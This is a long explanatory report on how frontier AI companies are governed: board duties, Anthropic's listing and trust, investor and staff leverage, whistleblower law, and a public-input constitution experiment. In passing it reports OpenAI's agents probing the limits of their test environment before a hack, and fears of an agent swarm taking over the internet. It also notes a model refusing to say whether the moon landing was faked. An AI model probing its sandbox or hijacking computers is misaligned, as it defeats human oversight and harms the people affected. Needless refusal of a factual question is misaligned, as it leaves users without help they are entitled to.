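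These duties leave directors considerable discretion, because Delaware judges rarely overrule a decision made honestly, on good information and without a conflict of interest. A board could delay a model for a year if it believed the company would eventually gain from the delay. It would have more trouble defending a decision to sacrifice the company's value purely for the public good. In 2024 a Delaware court dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, who argued that directors should consider the harm Meta does to the wider economy, since most of its shareholders also own stakes in other companies. The judge held that directors owe duties to shareholders only as investors in Meta.

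Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may therefore accept lower profits for safety. But the people affected cannot enforce this duty, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that PBC status does not make directors directly accountable to them.

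Delaware lets shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against other interests only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI, which is not listed, 2% would cost roughly $17 billion at the valuation implied by its March 2026 funding round. At Anthropic, a union pension fund could easily buy enough shares to sue. Winning would be much harder, because directors only have to show that they were informed and disinterested and that a sensible person could have made the same decision.

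xAI's parent, SpaceX, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas allows a listed company to refuse suits on its behalf by anyone with less than 3% of the shares, which at a company of SpaceX's size means tens of billions of dollars.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Formally, nobody could overrule the board. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat, and OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

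The board gave in within five days of dismissing Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the computers OpenAI trained its models on, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, since investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. He returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

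The directors had every legal power they needed to dismiss Altman, but they still lost because the staff and computing power could move elsewhere. A public body that won the right to appoint OpenAI's board would face the same problem. Still, this was not simply a case of investors overruling a decision about safety. The directors never properly explained their decision, many employees were loyal to Altman for reasons other than money, and a law firm's review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

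### What investors can withhold

Later investors in OpenAI made their funding depend on its restructuring. Those who provided $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion round that SoftBank led in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of that year. The charities and unions fighting the restructuring had nothing comparable to offer or withhold, which may help explain why they won conditions on it but did not block it.

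A frontier company also puts itself under pressure by ordering computing capacity years ahead. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal more than thirteen years of revenue, and the payments due in the coming year would slightly exceed that year's revenue. Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep providing money, and both probably depend on better models.

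Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. Their leverage comes from contracts. Chip and cloud suppliers have agreed to finance Anthropic when it reaches particular milestones, and the contracts specify what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The company is also in no immediate danger of running out of money. It had about $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's account, and expected to net about $117 billion from the sale of shares in November.

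### Shareholder proposals and the arithmetic of founders' votes

Anyone who has held $2,000 of a listed American company's shares for three years can propose a resolution for its annual meeting, within limits set by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Most of these resolutions are advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass.

Campaigners have used shareholder proposals mainly to ask for reports. In 2025 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to report on how they obtain and use data for AI. Other investors asked Alphabet to assess how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights, and asked Microsoft to report on whether it adequately checks how customers use its technology. None of these proposals passed, and none would have slowed model training.

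A defeated proposal can still embarrass a board if enough shareholders support it. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft went to a proposal from the same conservative group about where the company gets its AI data. In May 2024, a proposal asking Meta to report on misinformation from generative AI got only about 17% of votes, but Arjuna Capital, the investment firm that filed it, calculated that it had received just over half of the votes that insiders did not control.

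The difference comes from dual-class shares, a structure in which founders' shares carry more votes than ordinary ones. Suppose founders own a fraction *f* of the shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share. The founders' part of the vote is then

v = 10f / (10f + 1 − f).

Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5% of Meta in 2025. With ten votes for each of his shares and one for every other share, he had about 61% of the votes. If he opposes a proposal and half of all the other votes support it, it gets 19.5%. A founder with ten-vote shares keeps a majority as long as he owns more than one eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%.

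The SEC also lets a company exclude a proposal that shareholders have already voted on three times in five years, unless it got at least 25% of the vote the last time. The table shows how this affects outsiders, assuming everyone votes.

| Company | Votes that founders control | Result if half of the others agree | Share of the others needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (2025) | About 61% | 19.5% | 64% |
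| Alphabet (2025) | Just over half | Just under 25% | Just over half |
| SpaceX (June 2026) | More than 82% | Less than 9% | Impossible |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | At least 50.1% | About 25% | Half |

Microsoft and Amazon have one vote per share and no controlling founder, so campaigners there only need to persuade other shareholders. These are mostly large fund managers, who vote shares bought with other people's savings.

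The filing rules have also become less favourable to shareholders. In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for a company to exclude proposals as ordinary business or as too minor to matter to it. That November they announced that they would stop ruling on most disputes about exclusion for the 2026 season. A company could leave a proposal out if it believed it had a reasonable basis, and the shareholder would have to go to court, which large investors can afford but a small charity with $2,000 of stock probably can't.

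Anthropic's founders have a stronger position than the formula would give them. The seven of them own a company that holds a single Class F share, which always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give 80% of that stake away. If they relied on ordinary ten-vote shares, the gift would cut their part of the vote from about 53% to 17%, but the Class F share will still carry 50.1% afterwards.

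Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can direct that share. If they have no majority, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Investors have little financial reason to refuse such terms. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with dual-class shares also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years.

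The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes the Class F share as a way to insulate Anthropic's founders from outside pressure. The share protects them from shareholders who want faster growth, as supporters of a slower pace should want, but it protects them equally well from a church or a pension fund that buys shares to ask for more testing.

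### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic explained in 2023 that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over harm it does them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. The Trust is supposed to make directors weigh harm to the public, especially in extreme situations. For example, it might make sure managers have an incentive to check a future model for catastrophic risks rather than rush it to market.

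Anthropic's trustees can elect and remove their directors, advise the company and receive notice of certain major changes. According to the filing, they cannot set the company's strategy or run it day to day (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). So if they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, by contrast, can stop a release itself.

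Critics have worried most about who can overrule the trustees. From the start, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), Anthropic's arrangement was better than OpenAI's, but investors could use such a vote to end it. Since the listing, investors presumably cannot do this against the founders' wishes. But Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and he expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay.

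He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The four in office in October were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former central banker and a physicist. The safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees but has left.

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it called the structure an experiment and said people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It therefore kept a way to correct mistakes, and required larger majorities as the Trust's power grew. Wise reports that Anthropic has since defended the founders' votes by calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

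It is reasonable to have a way to overrule the Trust, since trustees can make bad decisions and nobody outside can vote them out. The case for it is weaker now that the founders can help use it. Dario Amodei runs the company and his sister Daniela chairs the board, so the people the Trust exists to supervise would help decide whether to overrule it. The Trust still gives some protection if the founders disagree with their staff, or when enough founders have left.

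### Two stock market listings

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list that year and that doing so would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days earlier, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack less than two months before.

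Safety may have been one reason OpenAI delayed its listing, but it cannot be the whole explanation. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) notes that a 2027 date had been reported in June, when the stated reason was that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had expected (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Altman had said he was happy to do the safety work as a private company, but OpenAI would still have to satisfy investors to raise the $20 billion.

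Altman's announcement that OpenAI would delay its IPO put pressure on Amodei, who published his call for a slower pace the next day. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, wrote that it was now up to Amodei to respond. Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO, filing publicly on 26 October and completing its listing in November at $83 a share. Including a private sale to suppliers, the offering raised nearly $120 billion before costs.

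A listing does help outsiders, because the company must publish its accounts, its risks and its rules for choosing directors. Much of what critics know about the Trust comes from Anthropic's filing. The stake needed to sue over how a PBC balances its duties also falls to $2 million. Bracy and her co-author say their coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, asked the SEC to pause or set conditions on OpenAI's listing until the company fully disclosed how its charity's control might affect investors. But the SEC's job is to see that buyers get the facts, and it cannot refuse a listing because a company's plans are bad for the public. It was also proposing to require less disclosure from the most valuable new listings.

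Listing OpenAI on the stock market could also weaken what campaigners have won. Fortune quotes a warning that the company might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if investors would not pay enough for OpenAI's shares because of the charity's control.

### Does competition matter more than ownership?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's explanation for the speed of AI development has little to do with who owns the companies. He writes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks of AI more acute. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because he had seen from the Hugging Face hack what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

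His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did, but it has not made the same commitment about limiting its pace. According to Mowshowitz, its filing shows that any slowdown would have to cover the whole industry and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research.

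Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies a standard idea from game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, to AI companies. In the two-company case, both would rather slow down together than race each other. But each can take the other's customers by racing if the other slows, and would fall behind by slowing if the other races. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with the outcome they like less. A promise to slow down if others do is no use to a rival that cannot check it, which is why Amodei starts with evaluators.

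Differences in ownership offer a rough test of Amodei's view. If ownership set the pace, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards answer largely to a charity and a trust, should be slower than the companies that founders dominate. Instead, Anthropic was winning the race in September, with OpenAI its main rival, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). This supports Amodei, but not conclusively. Alphabet and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need investors, and that need may cancel out whatever restraint their missions provide.

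The owners have also partly chosen to compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, the founders have some freedom to go slower, and they hold enough votes to ignore shareholders who object. Karpf doubts that a company with so much to gain should decide how fast is safe, even if its chief executive is sincere. Amodei could reply that he is asking governments to decide.

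The companies may be unable to agree on a slowdown without the government's help. Competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law. Lawfare quotes a statement that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages such cooperation. Fortune (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

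Competition probably explains better than ownership why no company stops alone, but ownership determines who would have to agree for all of them to stop. Twenty-six people hold the decisive votes over all five boards: the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors, Anthropic's seven founders and four trustees, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Zuckerberg and Musk. A law could bind all of them, and in November Amodei proposed one that would require audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. It would still bind Anthropic even if its founders changed their minds.

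## What can AI company staff and trade unions do?

The 26 people with the decisive votes depend on a few thousand researchers and engineers to build their models. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced its board to take back Sam Altman within five days by threatening to leave. No protest, lawsuit or shareholder vote has reversed a decision at the top of a frontier company so quickly. But the staff used their power to restore a chief executive, not to give the public a say. They are also not very representative of the public, since they are very well paid and many own shares in the companies they work for.

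AI company staff have leverage partly because their skills are scarce. Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it has had no layoffs in years, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Staff also know what a model did in testing before customers or regulators do, when a warning could still affect its release. They can also leave, though an employer has less to fear from this if a non-compete clause stops them from going straight to a competitor. California does not enforce these clauses, but DeepMind has used them to keep some people out of the industry for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

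### Project Maven and the Pentagon's return

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. This is still the clearest case of staff changing an AI company's policy, but the change did not last. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

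Anthropic had refused those terms two months earlier, because it wanted to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration cancelled Anthropic's contracts and designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label previously used only for foreign companies. On 27 February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Within two weeks, nearly 900 had signed. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief on Anthropic's behalf. These employees were helping a competitor, so their sincerity is hard to doubt.

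OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. OpenAI then added wording on surveillance, which was a partial success for its staff, though customers were deleting ChatGPT at the same time. Google's employees achieved less, as about 600 wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Google signed anyway. Charlie Bullock of LawAI thought that Google's contract lacked even the limited guarantee that OpenAI's appeared to contain, and that it obliged Google to remove technical safeguards that got in the government's way.

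The 2026 letter to Pichai had around 1,000 signatures, at a company with roughly 190,000 employees. The 2018 letter had about 4,000 when Google had about 85,000 employees, so the proportion who signed fell from nearly 5% to about 0.5%. A former employee who had resigned over Maven gives some reasons in Nolan (2026), *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*: layoffs have made technology workers more cautious, and after Maven Google shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Google had also just seen how the government treated a company that refused, which might have outweighed even 4,000 signatures.

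Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent months trying to stop the deal and then resigned. He said in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, written under the name turntrout, that watching leaders in AI ethics do nothing hurt the most.

### The union drive at DeepMind

Other DeepMind employees turned to a union, which can keep pressing after a letter has failed. Computer Weekly reports that in a vote of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind, 98% backed seeking recognition for the CWU and another union, Unite. Only people who had already joined the CWU could vote, so the result doesn't measure opinion across the office. A recognised union has the right to negotiate for everyone in the group it represents. Google refused voluntary recognition on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, as Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers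 talks* (2026) reports.

By December the London office was preparing for a ballot of about 1,200 employees. Organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as systems that would let armies automate killing. Google argues that staff could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this position, because an employer that is legally required to recognise a union has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays.

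The union could still ask for a right of refusal, and Google might grant one to keep people it cannot easily replace. But Google could give the work to somebody else, so the right would limit what the company does only if so many people used it that nobody competent was left to do the job.

The union drive has not changed any military contract, but organising has become somewhat easier. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. Unions remain rare in the industry. Steinhorn cites US figures showing that 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to one, against about 10% of workers elsewhere.

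### Gag clauses and the right to warn

Sofia Liguori took part in the union drive before she resigned from DeepMind in October. She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) contrasts her with researchers who left because they feared human extinction. She also made public that her employment contract forbade her ever to disparage the company. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) reports that within weeks a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Google has changed the contracts of new employees, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers want it to rewrite the old ones too. That would be safer for them, since a company can go back on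 a promise not to enforce a clause.

OpenAI had retreated in much the same way in May 2024, after Vox revealed that the company was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken back any such shares. Google and OpenAI probably gave way quickly because gag clauses are embarrassing once public and dropping them costs no revenue.

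The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, and that many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, provide an anonymous way to report risks, let staff take concerns to the public and promise not to retaliate.

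Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of this compulsory. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who used it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*.

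These rules have large gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law itself, but only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Employees with contracts outside California, such as DeepMind's in London, have neither protection. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who saw OpenAI's agents probing the limits of their test environment before the Hugging Face hack might have struggled to show that harm on that scale was foreseeable. The rules also protect only reports to officials and to responsible people inside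 the company, not to journalists.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover people who develop or deploy AI anywhere in the country and report security flaws or safety failures to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. It was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but none of the five companies has its headquarters there.

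### Jacob Coxon and the staff who want a slowdown

"Pacing the Frontier", the July statement in which AI company employees asked for the US government's help with a slowdown, eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Executives also signed it, so it was more an appeal from part of the industry than a staff revolt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the government's discouraging reply in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

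Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week. He had been there for four months, after working at OpenAI, and told Curi that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing both companies of endangering everyone was unlikely to raise their price. His post had more than 115 million views within days.

He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but thought the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. SB 53 would have been of little use to him because he was not reporting a violation, he worked on training models rather than managing their risks, and he wanted to tell the public.

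Two people who stayed at Anthropic made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that senior employees were the most concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). When people resign over safety, fewer worried people remain inside the company, so there is a case for staying and speaking out if the employer will tolerate it.

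Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI UK new supporters, and it may have influenced Amodei's call for a slower pace a few days later. Amodei gave other reasons, though he almost certainly knew about the public accusation from a former employee and two of his own managers. Neither company stopped, and OpenAI told reporters that week that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

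Some employees went further and endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence. One of them, Swante Scholz of DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Associated Press, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Their support helped the sponsors answer anyone who said that only outsiders wanted a ban, but it did not noticeably improve the bill's chances in Congress.

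### What unions elsewhere have won

Unions in other industries have more members and more experience of bargaining over machines. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild's agreement stops studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or using it to reduce a writer's credit. It also stops studios from making writers use AI, and requires them to tell writers if material they provide came from AI.

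| Workers | What the contract says | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television actors, 2023 | Studios need consent to make a digital copy of an actor and must pay for using it | Use wholly synthetic performers, after notice to the union and a chance to bargain |
| Politico journalists, 2024 | Management gives 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly change their work | Introduce it after the notice, with human oversight |
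| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2025 | No fully automated equipment; no new semi-automated equipment without agreement on staffing | Add semi-automated equipment once both sides agree |
| Video game actors, 2025 | Consent for digital copies, which actors can suspend for new material during a strike | Use copies with consent at other times |
| New York hospital nurses, 2026 | Their first contractual safeguards on AI | Buy and use AI within those safeguards |

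These clauses are binding, unlike most consultations about AI. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its contract by introducing two AI products without the required notice or adequate human oversight.

But all of these agreements govern how an employer uses AI at work. None affects whether OpenAI trains a more capable model or how it tests one. The writers came closest, but they only reserved the right to argue that studios may not use their scripts to train AI. The employers in the table mostly buy or license AI, so they could not promise to slow its development. And while American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, it generally leaves decisions about what a business makes to its owners.

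A union contract could put some pressure on AI developers through their customers. Nurses might demand that their hospital buy only AI systems that independent evaluators have tested, and developers of untested systems would lose sales if enough hospitals agreed. This would work better for medical software than for frontier models, which have many other buyers. Unions have so far tried to influence frontier companies through politics instead, for example by petitioning California's attorney general over OpenAI's restructuring.

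### Shares, dismissals and automation

Employees of frontier AI companies can lose a lot of money by challenging their employers. Much of their pay comes in shares, which may lose value if a model is delayed or a contract is lost, and employees who leave early give up any shares that have not vested. Once they can sell their shares, the money makes it easier to resign. Anthropic's listing may therefore increase both the number of employees who can afford to speak out and the number who are reluctant to hurt the share price.

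Staff who protest can also lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with Israel. Google said the employees had disrupted the workplace. SB 53 would not have protected them, because they were protesting against a contract, not reporting a catastrophic risk.

AI may be a bigger threat to staff's leverage. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing most of the code the company added to its own systems, and in September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". For now this may make the remaining researchers more valuable, because each of them directs more work. But if AI can eventually direct that work too, the companies will have much less reason to fear a walkout. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that this is why staff should unionise now.

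Liguori thinks a strike would still hurt Google, because models like Gemini need continuous maintenance. Game actors anticipated a similar problem and won the right to stop their digital copies from being used to record new lines during a strike. The same kind of right at DeepMind would have to stop Google from using Gemini to do the strikers' work, but Google could refuse even to discuss that if it recognised the union only for pay, hours and holidays.

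## What happens when citizens are invited to decide?

Staff at a frontier company can threaten to leave, but members of the public have no comparable leverage, so a company that asks for their views also decides what to ask and what to do with the answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all run such consultations since 2022. Governments and universities have held their own, often with residents chosen by lot. None of these organisers had to adopt the participants' recommendations.

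### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written statement of how they should behave. In 2023 the constitution was a list of principles its staff had compiled from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that experiments with public participation in technology, tried letting members of the public write the list. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe each step, including the many that depended on their own judgement.

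A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. The researchers included only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people whom AI will still affect.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants could therefore say how a chatbot should talk to people, but had no obvious way to say whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

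The researchers used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults, and demands that training on principles could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

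### How Polis ranks statements

If Polis simply counted votes, a large majority could write every rule. It therefore sorts participants into groups that have voted alike and favours statements that do well in all of them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, from the charity behind Polis, explains the calculation. For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member agrees with a statement:

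(agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and have little effect once a hundred people have voted.

Suppose there are two groups, of 900 and 100 people, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree, group of 900 | Agree, group of 100 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 856/902 × 21/102 ≈ 0.20 |
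| Statement B | 675 | 75 | 75% | 676/902 × 76/102 ≈ 0.56 |

Statement B ranks first, although 125 fewer people agree with it. Ranking statements this way protects people who are regularly outvoted, such as members of a religious minority facing a rule that offends them. It also gives them a lot of power, because one more agreement in the smaller group would raise B's score about nine times as much as one more in the larger group.

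The people who gain this power don't have to be vulnerable. Polis forms its groups from votes, not from poverty or discrimination, so the smaller group could be wealthy investors. A hundred people who agreed in advance to vote the same way might also become a group and get something close to a veto. The Computational Democracy Project itself cautions that the score can vary a lot depending on how the software draws the groups.

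*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying the groups' agreement rates can also lead Polis to prefer a statement that most of the larger group does not support over one with majority support in both groups. Suppose two groups make up 70% and 30% of the participants, and 60% of all participants support a statement. If 60% of each group agrees, the statement scores 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 43% of the larger group does, it scores 0.43.

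Blair and colleagues propose scoring each statement across many divisions of the participants instead of a single division into groups. For every other statement, they would split participants into those who agreed with it and those who did not, check how well the statement being scored did on both sides, and average the results. In their experiments, this approach also worked better than Polis when people had voted on only some of the statements.

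Collective Constitutional AI required a statement to have broad support in both of the groups that Polis found among the participants, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe it as a kind of majority rule. One group was nearly twice the size of the other, and a statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. Even if everyone in the larger group agreed with a statement, about 72% of the smaller group had to agree too. If support was equal in both groups, it had to be about 85% in each. People who disagreed with both groups had no protection.

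A threshold this high also favours statements that few people would dispute, such as "AI should be respectful". The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, found some contributions too vague to be useful, such as "AI should be more convenient". It blamed the organisers for explaining too little about how language models work.

### From statements to a trained model

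Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers set the threshold to match, taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 as well. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI picks whichever of two answers better fits such an instruction, and the model learns from these choices.

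Researchers trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution emphasised impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
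|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Resemblance to Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every group | Higher |

Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the models were. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The public's model gave answers that matched Americans' political opinions less closely, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This would fit with people wanting a chatbot to be impartial rather than to agree with them.

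Only the constitutions differed, so they probably caused these differences. The contribution of public participation is less clear, because Anthropic's staff could have written principles about impartiality and disability themselves. The researchers also had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

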